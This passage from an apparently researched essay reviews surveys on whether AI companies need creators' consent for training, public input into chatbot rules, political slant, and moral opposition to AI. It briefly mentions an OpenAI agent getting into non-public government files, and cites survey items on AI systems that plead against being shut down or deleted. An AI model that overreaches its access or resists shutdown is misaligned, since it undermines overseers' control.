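The European question is about different material. The law the campaigners oppose would cover posts, photos, location data and voice recordings, and nearly everyone has some of those, while few people have published a novel. Respondents may have been thinking about their own privacy rather than fairness to artists, in which case a licence fee for novelists would do nothing for them. Between 52% and 72% didn't trust technology companies to protect their personal data when developing AI. The answers also show that a later opt-out doesn't satisfy most people, but we can't tell whether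 it helps at all, because no comparison group answered the question without one.

### The public and people who build AI

The most lopsided result comes from an academic survey by Loakman and Lin, which had no client. Of the 212 members of the public surveyed, 90% opposed training without consent and 4% favoured it. Of the 76 AI practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% favoured it.

Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should need "explicit informed consent" to use material that anyone can find online, with YouTube videos, PDFs and posts on social media as examples, but they present the result as opposition to training on copyrighted material. Someone who wanted consent might have been thinking of an artist's videos or of their own holiday posts. People also know the phrase "informed consent" from medicine, and it's hard to be against it.

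The researchers found volunteers through mailing lists, social media and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. Most respondents were European, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. People who are angry about AI are probably more likely to click on a survey about it, and there is some sign that this happened. Only 10% of the public respondents expected AI to have a good long-term effect on society, compared with 17% in a larger American survey by Pew. Among practitioners, 33% expected this, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. The countries and questions differed, but both the 90% and the 64% may well be too high.

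The gap between the groups could come from practitioners' career interests as well as their knowledge. It is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. A randomly chosen practitioner would be more favourable to training without consent than a randomly chosen member of the public about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

Ignorance can't easily explain why 64% of practitioners objected, because Loakman and Lin excluded those who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Even if ignorance explained the whole gap between the public's 90% and the practitioners' 64%, about seven in ten of the public's objections would remain. The best counterargument is that these practitioners were unusually critical volunteers, since 46% of them thought AI's current effect on society was negative. With only 76 practitioners, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 11 points even in a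 random sample.

The two groups were further apart on creativity. Seventy-four percent of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. On a scale from 1 to 5, the public averaged 1.50 and practitioners 2.53, and a random practitioner would be more favourable than a random member of the public about 73% of the time. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative. Practitioners seem to differ from the public more in their views of what AI can do than in their views of what companies may take for training.

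### Adding a cost

It is easy to say that companies should ask permission if the requirement has no downside for you. ARIA's main question did mention a possible downside, which was that some companies might train their models elsewhere. But only 33% of respondents supported AI companies training models in Australia, and many of the others may have seen losing this business as a benefit.

The answers of the 33%, about 500 people, are therefore more informative, and 71% of this group would still keep the permission rule. In the whole sample, 78% said a company should need permission even if it claimed national security as a reason. The timing may have helped the recording industry, because 68% said they trusted AI companies less after an OpenAI agent got into non-public government files. None of these questions, as ARIA reports them, involved accepting a worse chatbot or a higher price.

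Support for an AI principle can fall when people consider its trade-offs. Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, had 2,036 people rate 20 principles for AI, and then tested the principles against explicit trade-offs. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would mean the United States giving up control, but support for child safety and corporate accountability held up. The reported results don't cover training data, so we don't know whether support for requiring consent would fall or hold up.

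The firm Talbot Mills ran focus groups in Australia for SafeAI, a campaign by the Minderoo foundation, and reported them in *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026). Its survey of 2,010 adults had found that 72% were concerned about copyright issues from AI training. Copyright ranked only 14th of the 17 worries listed, and even the lowest-ranked concerned 66%, which suggests that people will say they are concerned about most things on a list.

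The focus groups heard a proposal modelled on radio, in which AI companies pay a capped fee that goes to artists. All six groups saw this as a fair compromise, and Talbot Mills concluded that people were open to a workable deal "rather than defending the current copyright system". A scheme like this could pay artists without letting any of them refuse, which fits poorly with the 74% in ARIA's poll who said creators should have the right to decide. Perhaps some people who favour permission in a poll would settle for payment. But the groups were small, and people in a group tend to agree with whatever sounds reasonable.

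The participants wondered who would police companies based overseas under the proposal, and one asked whether creators would get "like, one cent". They were not keen on weakening copyright to attract investment. They thought the companies that profit should pay, not taxpayers or users, though some accepted that subscribers might end up paying anyway.

### Paying more for a picture

Prices are a better test than opinions. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, used a method called conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, including price. The researchers estimate how much each feature raises the chance that people choose a product and how much each extra dollar lowers it. Then

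willingness to pay = effect of the feature / effect of one dollar.

In the first experiment, 200 people chose between T-shirts with AI-generated pictures. The effect on their choices was 1.16 for imitating the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha and −0.15 for each extra dollar of price, so the style was worth about $7.52 (or $7.70 using the rounded effects). People will pay extra for an artist's style, which is one reason artists want a share of the money.

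The second experiment tested payment to the artist by having 168 people choose between AI-generated prints priced from $14.99 to $49.99. The artist got nothing, a percentage of each sale, or a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style. In a fourth version, the AI used no artist's style. People valued a print more when the artist got a percentage than when the artist got nothing, and they also valued the prints that used nobody's style. The flat fee had a positive estimated effect, but Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero.

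The flat fee is the closest of these to a licence for training data. In the same study, 87% agreed that artists should be fairly compensated if an AI uses their style. So people may sincerely want artists to get paid and still not pay noticeably more for a picture from a company that bought a training licence. The study had 168 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

The results also call for caution because nobody spent any money, and people are often more generous when payment is hypothetical. In addition, the prints imitated particular artists, so participants could see whom they would be paying. It is harder to picture a novelist whose book is one of millions in a chatbot's training data.

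No follow-up study seems to have offered real customers a choice between two equally good chatbots, one trained only on licensed work and costing $2 more a month. People judged Emma more harshly for using a poem when its human author had refused permission, but no published experiment appears to have varied consent, payment and non-profit use separately in a story about training.

### What artists and writers ask for

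Creators' organisations report strong support for licensing. Publishers Weekly describes a survey by ALCS, a British society that collects payments for authors. Respondents were not necessarily opposed to training if they gave permission (91%), were fairly compensated (96%) and were credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence, under which one body negotiates for everyone, and 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out. In Australia, 1,304 members answered the Copyright Agency's *Member survey on GenAI*. Of these, 86% wanted the government to make sure creators are compensated when overseas developers use their work, and 65% had tried generative AI themselves.

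These organisations collect fees, and people join them to get paid. Self-selection is even stronger in government consultations. In the British one, 88% of those who used the online survey wanted licences in all cases. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, over 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses to the consultation were based on template letters.

The 252 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) were less united about money. The study reports that 81% wanted developers to disclose in detail what they train on. But when asked what compensation would be fair, the artists gave very different answers:

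| Answer | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| A share of revenue or profit, in one of three forms | 25% |
| No compensation, but no for-profit use | 22% |
| Would donate their work freely | 20% |
| None of the listed options | 10% |
| A flat fee | 9% |
| Other answers | 14% |

The 22% are a problem for a simple version of the bargain view because they object to somebody else making a profit, and paying them wouldn't change that. A non-profit model might satisfy them, but it might not satisfy the 10% who rejected every option. The artists also disagreed about whether AI pictures in their style should belong to them, with 44% saying yes and 36% no. 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 46% called them a positive development for art, so at least a few must have thought both.

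Asking artists once for consent may not be enough, even for those who want to be asked. In interviews with 20 creative workers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all said that AI wasn't yet good enough to replace them, but many worried that it would be. An illustrator who agrees while the generator is a clumsy assistant may regret it when a later version takes her clients. The workers also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, for instance after they had left. Credit is complicated too, because some creators fear it would associate them with bad AI pictures, as Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*.

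There is some evidence that creators act on these views. A study for the European Parliament (2025) reports that creators produce less after learning that developers are training on their work. The compliance view predicts this sort of withdrawal, though creators may cut back because they expect to earn less rather than because they feel wronged.

Others carry on and use AI themselves. Meng and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, and 13 were still taking part in 2025. The painters first resisted AI, then adopted it for practical reasons, often because their peers had. Their worries about copyright grew over the same years.

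## What people accept in shaping a model's values and personality

A company that had permission for every work in its training data would still have to decide how its chatbot behaves, such as whether it jokes, takes sides on abortion or refuses to write erotica. Developers settle much of this during fine-tuning, and their choices affect everyone who uses the chatbot, including people who have never published anything.

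### Ratings and written rules

Most developers rely heavily on human ratings when they fine-tune a chatbot. They train a second model to predict which of two answers a rater would pick, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score highly on that model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a choice between two answers doesn't record why the rater preferred one, or how strongly. A rater who slightly prefers a cheerful tone counts as much as one who can't stand it.

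Averaging raters' preferences makes this worse. Suppose 60 raters in 100 like a chatty chatbot, 40 like a curt one, and the model that scores answers can't distinguish between the two kinds of user. It will score chatty answers somewhat higher, and a chatbot trained to get high scores may end up chatty nearly all the time, rather than in 60% of conversations. If the company had recruited 45 people who liked chattiness and 55 who didn't, its chatbot might be curt with everybody.

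It matters who rates a model's answers. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the raters have often been crowdworkers, tech workers and university students. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research in which chatbots' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. The raters may not be the only cause, since the training data could lean the same way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that collections of ratings mostly reward information and usefulness, and give less weight to well-being and civic values.

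Developers can also write their principles down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the "root" rules, which cover things like helping to build weapons. The lowest-ranked rules are guidelines that context can override. If you ask ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules but acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully. People could therefore approve of a rule and still dislike what the chatbot does.

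### Asking the public about the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents the project as a response to a growing view that developers shouldn't decide alone how their models behave. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly match the adult population, voted on proposed rules and could add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that it performed as well as the model trained on Anthropic's own principles, or better. This suggests that using public input need not make a model perform worse, but a performance test doesn't measure whether people would accept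 the rules.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. They weren't asked to read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then had its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time.

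If OpenAI calculated that figure by comparing one pair of answers at a time, random rankings would have scored 50%. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that aren't in the written rules.

Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI responded in three ways:

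- It clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for adults, which a large share supported, until it had done more work on safeguards.

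The public got a clearer version of a rule OpenAI already had, but not the two larger changes. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse, because participants judged each answer separately, and someone who approves of an erotic story for an adult hasn't considered how to keep it away from children. But this also means the consultation couldn't show what people would want after thinking about the trade-offs.

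People's own words suggest that they may agree on general principles but disagree about what those principles mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other request reached 25%. Some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted facts that "political correctness" supposedly hides. A rule like "be truthful" would win almost any vote, but people would disagree again as soon as someone asked the AI about a disputed subject.

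People were more openly divided over safety restrictions. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. These percentages are rough because two researchers who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

### Political slant

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias. On average, they saw no clear slant in Google's models.

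When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers better and less biased. They also trusted them more and said they were more likely to use the model.

Whether people see a chatbot as slanted also depends on what others say about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both Democrats and Republicans then saw more bias in it and were less persuaded by it. A company could make its chatbot more balanced and still lose trust if politicians keep calling it partisan.

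The Trump administration has demanded AI that is "free from ideological bias", but *AI’s Political Architecture* notes that it gave no guidance on how to measure this. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a measure. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as gun control, and had each of them rate four AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Approval runs from 0 to 1. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the average approval from the two sides of an issue, the most neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap,

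|*s*₁ − *s*₂|,

among the answers on the "Pareto frontier". An answer is on the frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. Without this condition, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

The researchers compared five models' ordinary answers with three kinds they had requested from GPT: one for each side, and a balanced one with a paragraph for each. Averaged over 20 issues, the results were:

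| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side rated a balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that took its own side. Grok, made by xAI, had almost no gap either, but mainly because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models. Grok also leaned in opposite directions on different issues, which can't be seen from its average.

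Balance reduced approval much more on some subjects. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

These results suggest that most people would be content with a model trained to be balanced. But neither study asked whether companies should train for this, and both made the model neutral by giving it instructions after it was trained. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale didn't prompt people to think about politics, but 265 of the 1,500 people in their data asked for an AI that doesn't push opinions or show bias, and 12 wanted one that takes a position.

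Approval from both sides gives an answer public legitimacy but doesn't make it true, so equal approval is also a poor goal where one side has the facts wrong. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", since some facts and principles may matter more than seeming unbiased.

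### Human-like chatbots and claims of feeling

Only 15% of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed views, so about 9% of all respondents were in favour and 5% against. Those in favour often just wanted a friendly tone. Those against wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships.

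People can want a human-like chatbot without believing that it has a mind. One person wrote that AI has no feelings but that "a false compassion would go a long way". The effect of the companion video made by Chen and colleagues suggests that others may be less clear about the difference. In their second experiment, people who had watched the video on how the models produce text were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. A developer that makes its chatbot seem less like a machine may therefore please some users but make them less careful.

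None of these studies asked whether developers should train a chatbot to claim feelings or to deny having them. The closest evidence is about what people may do to an AI that claims them. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, had 589 Americans rate how acceptable various actions are, from 1 to 7. About 70 people rated each one:

| Action | Average acceptability |
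|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Forcing a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 |
| A company deceiving an AI about its intended use during development | 2.44 |
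| A company giving an AI false training data to make its results biased | 1.50 |

Many people seem to doubt an AI's claim to have feelings, or to think the claim doesn't outweigh the owner's right to switch the AI off. They might still object to a company training its chatbot to deny having feelings. Someone who would delete an AI companion without hesitation could think the company shouldn't decide what the chatbot says about itself, especially if nobody knows whether it has feelings.

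The bottom row is the only one about training data, and people condemned the practice it describes almost as strongly as letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons (1.31). Of those who rated it, 95% called it dishonest and 57% called it risky, and biased results would hurt the people who rely on them, so we can't conclude that they felt sorry for the AI. But the result does suggest that secretly slanting a model's training data goes well beyond what the public will tolerate in shaping its views.

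People are less sure what to do about AI that really could feel something. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 31% of the public agreed with government bans on such systems and 41% disagreed. Regulation was more popular, with 66% of the public wanting it immediately, compared with 41% of AI researchers. Concern for the AI may not be the main reason for this support, because 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

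### Accepting the process and accepting the result

OpenAI said a key goal of its consultation was to make the way it shapes its models more legitimate. It also worried that people might not trust a process with so many automated steps, in which software proposed some of the rule changes. But it didn't show participants its final proposals, so we don't know whether they thought the rules reflected their views, or whether taking part made them more willing to accept rules they disliked.

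Bowers and Robinson's account of fair procedure gives some reason to expect consultation to help, at least with the process. But a defendant in court gets her own hearing, while most ChatGPT users would only learn that OpenAI had listened to a thousand other people.

The experiment on political neutrality offers indirect evidence that people judge whether something is fair separately from whether they like it. When an answer gave both sides instead of only their own, people's approval of it fell by a little under 10% on average, but their rating of its fairness fell by 2% at most. If people react to consultations in the same way, asking the public would do more for a company's reputation for fairness than for the popularity of its rules. That assumption is very uncertain, because reading a balanced paragraph is very different from having a say in how a company trains its models.

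The most useful people to ask would be those who didn't get what they wanted. OpenAI could randomly invite half of a large group to a consultation, then ask everyone in the group who wanted tailored political content, invited or not, whether the company decided fairly and whether they accept its refusal. If the invited people were more likely to call the decision process fair but no more likely to accept the refusal, the consultation would have increased acceptance of the process but not of the rule.

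## Whether objections to AI would yield to evidence of benefit

A company that would rather not pay creators or consult the public could try to win people over by showing that its AI does a lot of good. The main evidence that this often wouldn't work comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which psychologists surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

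Opponents of AI were a minority for every use, ranging from 6% to 44% of people. Most of these opponents showed the consequence insensitivity described earlier.

The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to a summary of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the headlines moralised AI more than they did genetically modified (GM) food or vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The headlines are evidence about how journalists write, and a loud minority could account for much of the moralising.

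All four examples are uses of AI, and people can like or dislike a product regardless of what they think of how the company trained it. So the study doesn't directly measure how people who object to training would respond to proof of its benefits.

### Asking people to imagine large benefits

Yoel Inbar, one of the psychologists on the AI study, had earlier studied opposition to GM food. For Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), participants said whether they agreed with two statements about genetically engineering plants and animals: "I do not oppose this", and that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers counted people who rejected the first and accepted the second as absolutist (that is, consequence-insensitive) opponents.

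The AI study also measured two related attitudes. Quantity insensitivity means thinking that a little of something is as wrong as a lot, and universalism means thinking it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. A person can hold either view without being closed-minded. Most people, for example, are universalists about slavery. Someone who objects to AI training because of its scale should score as sensitive to quantity, since she minds the copying of one novel much less than the copying of seven million.

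It's doubtful that people mean their answers to such questions literally. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), 636 Germans first said how strongly they supported or opposed GM crops for human consumption. Opponents then read three absolutist statements, one for each of the attitudes above, and supporters read mirror-image versions. The average number of statements they agreed with was:

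| Strength of view | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.97 | 1.44 |
| Medium | 2.39 | 1.37 |
| Strong | 2.65 | 1.43 |

Opponents were clearly more absolutist. But even those who only tended to oppose GM crops agreed with about two of the three statements. It would be odd to lean slightly against something and also want it banned however much good it did. Supporters agreed with nearly half of their own set of statements, one of which was that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Some people probably agree with statements like these to show which side they are on.

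Respondents may also not accept the premise. Someone who believes that AI lawyers invent court cases may find it hard to imagine a safe one and answer with an unsafe one in mind. Psychologists have had much the same dispute about GM food.

### The dispute over genetically modified food

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin) found that 64% of Americans opposed GM food and that 71% of these opponents were absolutists. A later study, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin), found that 87.4% of opponents in Germany and 93.1% in France were consequence insensitive. GM food has more opponents than any of the AI uses, but most opponents of either say that benefits wouldn't sway them.

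Critics think most of this opposition is about consequences. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value, in which case better evidence should reassure them. *No absolutism here* (2016) points out that the best predictor of opposition in Scott and colleagues' own data was how harmful people thought GM food was.

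Researchers also disagree about the role of emotion. Scott and colleagues found that absolutists were more easily disgusted than other people, especially by the thought of eating GM food. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) also found a link with disgust, but when they used more detailed measures, fear was the better predictor, particularly a tendency to feel creeped out by strange things. The difference matters to a company hoping to change minds, because proof of safety might calm fear but do little to reduce disgust.

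People who give an absolutist answer might still change their minds. Inbar and colleagues reported in 2019 that opposition to GM food responded specifically to arguments that answered people's moral objections. If opposition to AI works the same way, a company answering an illustrator who calls AI art theft would do better to explain how it obtained its training images than to list the benefits of image generators.

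### Better AI and real safety records

Many people did become more accepting when researchers described a more modest improvement. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) distinguish objections that fade as technology improves from objections that persist however good it becomes. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the study's 2,357 participants accepted automation for about 30% of occupations today, and for 58% when they imagined an AI that was cheaper and better than a human. Between 94% and 96% endorsed AI as a tool that supports human workers.

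Better AI would nearly double the number of jobs that people would hand over, but they would still keep 42% for humans. This fits with the moralisation study better than it may seem, because Friis and Riley asked everyone, including people whose doubts were only about quality, while the questions about consequence insensitivity concern people who already oppose AI. But both studies rely on people's predictions of their own reactions, which are not always accurate.

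Self-driving cars are a case where real evidence is available. *Please let the robots have this one*, published in The Argument, describes a poll in which 28% of respondents wanted their city or town to allow these cars and 41% wanted to ban them. Yet Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles without causing a fatal crash. A team that reads the reports of serious crashes found 30 to 40 involving Waymo's cars in each six-month period, with the Waymo at fault in only one or two.

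Many of the 41% may never have seen the evidence, so this doesn't show that they ignore it. Researchers could show the crash record to half of a sample and then ask everyone whether to allow the cars. A similar test for AI training would need a real benefit that depended on the disputed works, such as a medical tool that performs worse without them.

Another option is to vary the consequences in a story, so that participants don't have to imagine unlimited benefits. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers acknowledge that these statements are less suited to testing whether opposition depends on results. The questions would have to vary things like how well a weapon works and how many civilians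 it harms to test that.

### One factor behind four attitudes

In the moralisation study, people's attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and companions were correlated. The researchers explain this with a latent factor, which they infer from the pattern of answers rather than measure directly. Psychologists infer a general mental ability in the same way, because people who do well on vocabulary questions tend to do well on number puzzles too.

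In the simplest version, each answer depends partly on the factor and partly on things specific to that question. A number called a loading measures how closely an answer follows the factor. If the factor is the only thing that two answers share, then

correlation between the answers = first loading × second loading.

If, for example, AI art had a loading of 0.8 on a single factor and legal AI had a loading of 0.7, the correlation between answers about the two should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers check whether one factor can reproduce all the correlations between answers at once, or whether they need several. One factor was enough here, and the researchers concluded that opposition comes from a general moral sentiment rather than from weighing the risks and benefits of each use.

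But a consistent principle would produce the same pattern. Suppose Ruth thinks that companies shouldn't train AI on people's writing without asking. She has a reason to object to the chatbot, the legal tool and the companion, since all of them may run on models trained this way, and she will probably object to image generators too. Her four answers would agree because she applied one rule to all of them. General distrust of technology companies could also produce a single factor. To distinguish a reflex from Ruth's principle, researchers could add a fifth case, such as a chatbot trained only on writing used with permission, and see whether people object to it less.

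An earlier version of the study, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that opponents distinguish between uses. Most opponents of AI art, companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. Chatbots were the exception, perhaps because people know them well enough to have practical complaints about them.

The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. These reasons could be rationalisations, and a summary of the research says that someone who offers one weak objection after another is probably feeling rather than thinking. But people often give the reason they expect to persuade a stranger. A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong may tell her colleagues that meat is bad for the climate, and sincerely believe both.

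### Refusing AI when it would help

Surveys can't show whether people act on what they say. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a follow-up with participants from two earlier surveys, 75 days after one and 573 days after the other. Participants did a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42% less use of AI.

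If people with an average score used AI on 50 occasions out of 100, people one standard deviation above average would use it on about 29. If the effect compounds, people two standard deviations above would use it on about 17. Neither figure is zero, so some people with strong moral objections probably used it anyway.

This is the best evidence in the study that the objections are sincere, because people gave something up by refusing. The long gap also makes it unlikely that they refused AI just to be consistent with their survey answers. But people with high scores may also have less practice with AI or trust its grades less, which would give them ordinary reasons to use it less. As we saw earlier, people who compared AI to a thief also trusted it less.

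People who refuse to consider AI's benefits may still respond to other facts, such as whether the artists agreed, so their refusal does not show that their minds are closed.

### Five qualities that predict acceptance

Eriksson and colleagues come to almost the opposite conclusion, that people judge each use of AI by what it is like. Their survey, in which people accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious, covered 100 actions in all. Each participant saw 12 of them and ticked which of five qualities applied:

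- it is risky
- it creates benefit to someone
- it is dishonest
- it is unnatural
- it reduces accountability

They then rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7. To test whether the qualities predict acceptability, the researchers predicted each action's average rating with a formula based on the other 99. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average ratings between actions. With only risk and benefit in the formula, this fell to 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than practical results.

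The 91.4% is probably too high. A participant who dislikes AI companions may tick "dishonest" and "unnatural" because she dislikes them. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues calculated each action's qualities by giving equal weight to people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variance, which is still a lot.

This framework and the single factor are compatible because they explain different things. The moralisation study is about how people differ in the judgments they make, while Eriksson's framework is mostly about how actions differ in the judgments they receive. Differences between actions accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so a general dislike of AI among some people could account for much of the rest.

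The formula also gives a rough idea of where evidence of benefit might help. For personal uses, such as asking an AI for advice, it is:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality's score is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. If the share who see a benefit rises from 40% to 70% and nothing else changes, predicted acceptability rises by 2.72 × 0.3, or about 0.8 points. For organisations' uses of AI, the same rise adds only 0.3 points, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Dishonesty and unnaturalness had much larger effects. Training is something organisations do, so a company that advertises its benefits may be addressing a minor concern.

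This is speculative, because comparing different actions can't show what would happen if people changed their minds about one of them. How people saw the benefits also gives the company some hope. Those who accepted an action and those who rejected it largely agreed about how risky it was compared with other actions (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed about how beneficial it was (0.20). Opponents may not know about the benefits, or may be unwilling to admit them.

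None of the five qualities is about consent. The researchers chose them from 12 candidates in a pilot survey of 120 people, keeping those that best predicted acceptability across 88 uses of AI. Most uses, such as summarising a meeting, don't obviously take anything from anyone. The pilot could therefore easily have eliminated a concern that is decisive for training but irrelevant to summarising meetings.

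### Whether consent should depend on benefits

The description of Inzlicht's talk in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) says that moralisation makes people "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". This is a fair complaint about someone who insists that medical AI gives bad advice and won't look at any trials. It is less fair to Ruth, because no medical trial can show whether the company needed to ask her.

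But someone who thinks consent matters doesn't have to be an absolutist. Jauernig and colleagues draw on a distinction by the philosopher Terrance McConnell. An absolutist thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, but most people who reject judging acts by their consequences alone still give consequences some weight. For example, it is right to take a stranger's boat without permission to save a drowning child, but you should still pay for the scratches, and it would be wrong to take the boat just to go fishing.

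The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a company needed Ruth's novel to train a model that would cure a disease, she might agree that it could use the novel and still expect to be paid. But she might say it should have asked if it only wanted a better chatbot. Evidence of benefit would then weaken her objection only if the benefit were very large and the company couldn't get it by asking her permission.

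Ruth can't express this by answering the standard survey question, which is whether to prohibit a practice whatever its benefits. She could say no and still believe that the company wronged her, or say yes because she finds the question offensive. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of views on gene editing in the United States and Canada, describes this reaction as a response to a "taboo trade-off". People sometimes refuse to weigh two things against each other because they find the choice repugnant, as most parents would if you asked how much money they wanted for their child.

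However, an absolute veto for Ruth becomes hard to defend if the benefits are great and she loses almost nothing, especially when the people who would benefit are sick and she is only annoyed. Copyright law already allows some uses without the owner's permission. A better survey would vary the size of the benefit and ask separately whether the company did wrong, whether the law should stop it, and what it owes the author. If people changed only their answer about the law, they would have come to tolerate the training because of the evidence without coming to think it was fair.

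### Who objects

People who use AI tend to object to it less. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between experience with AI and acceptance of it. If you picked two people at random, the more experienced one would also be more accepting about 57% of the time. The table compares this with other predictors, some from studies described earlier.

| Predictor | What people judged or did | Size |
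|---|---|---|
| Moralisation score | Using AI in a grading task | 42% less use for each standard deviation |
| General experience with AI | 100 ways to use or treat AI | Correlation of 0.22 with acceptance |
| Experience with a particular personal use | The same use | Typical correlation of 0.34 with acceptance |
| Using AI, in CCIA's poll | Letting AI learn from online content | Supporters lead by 37 points among users; opponents lead by about 35 among others |
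| Building AI, in Loakman and Lin's survey | Training without consent | 64% of practitioners opposed, 90% of the public |
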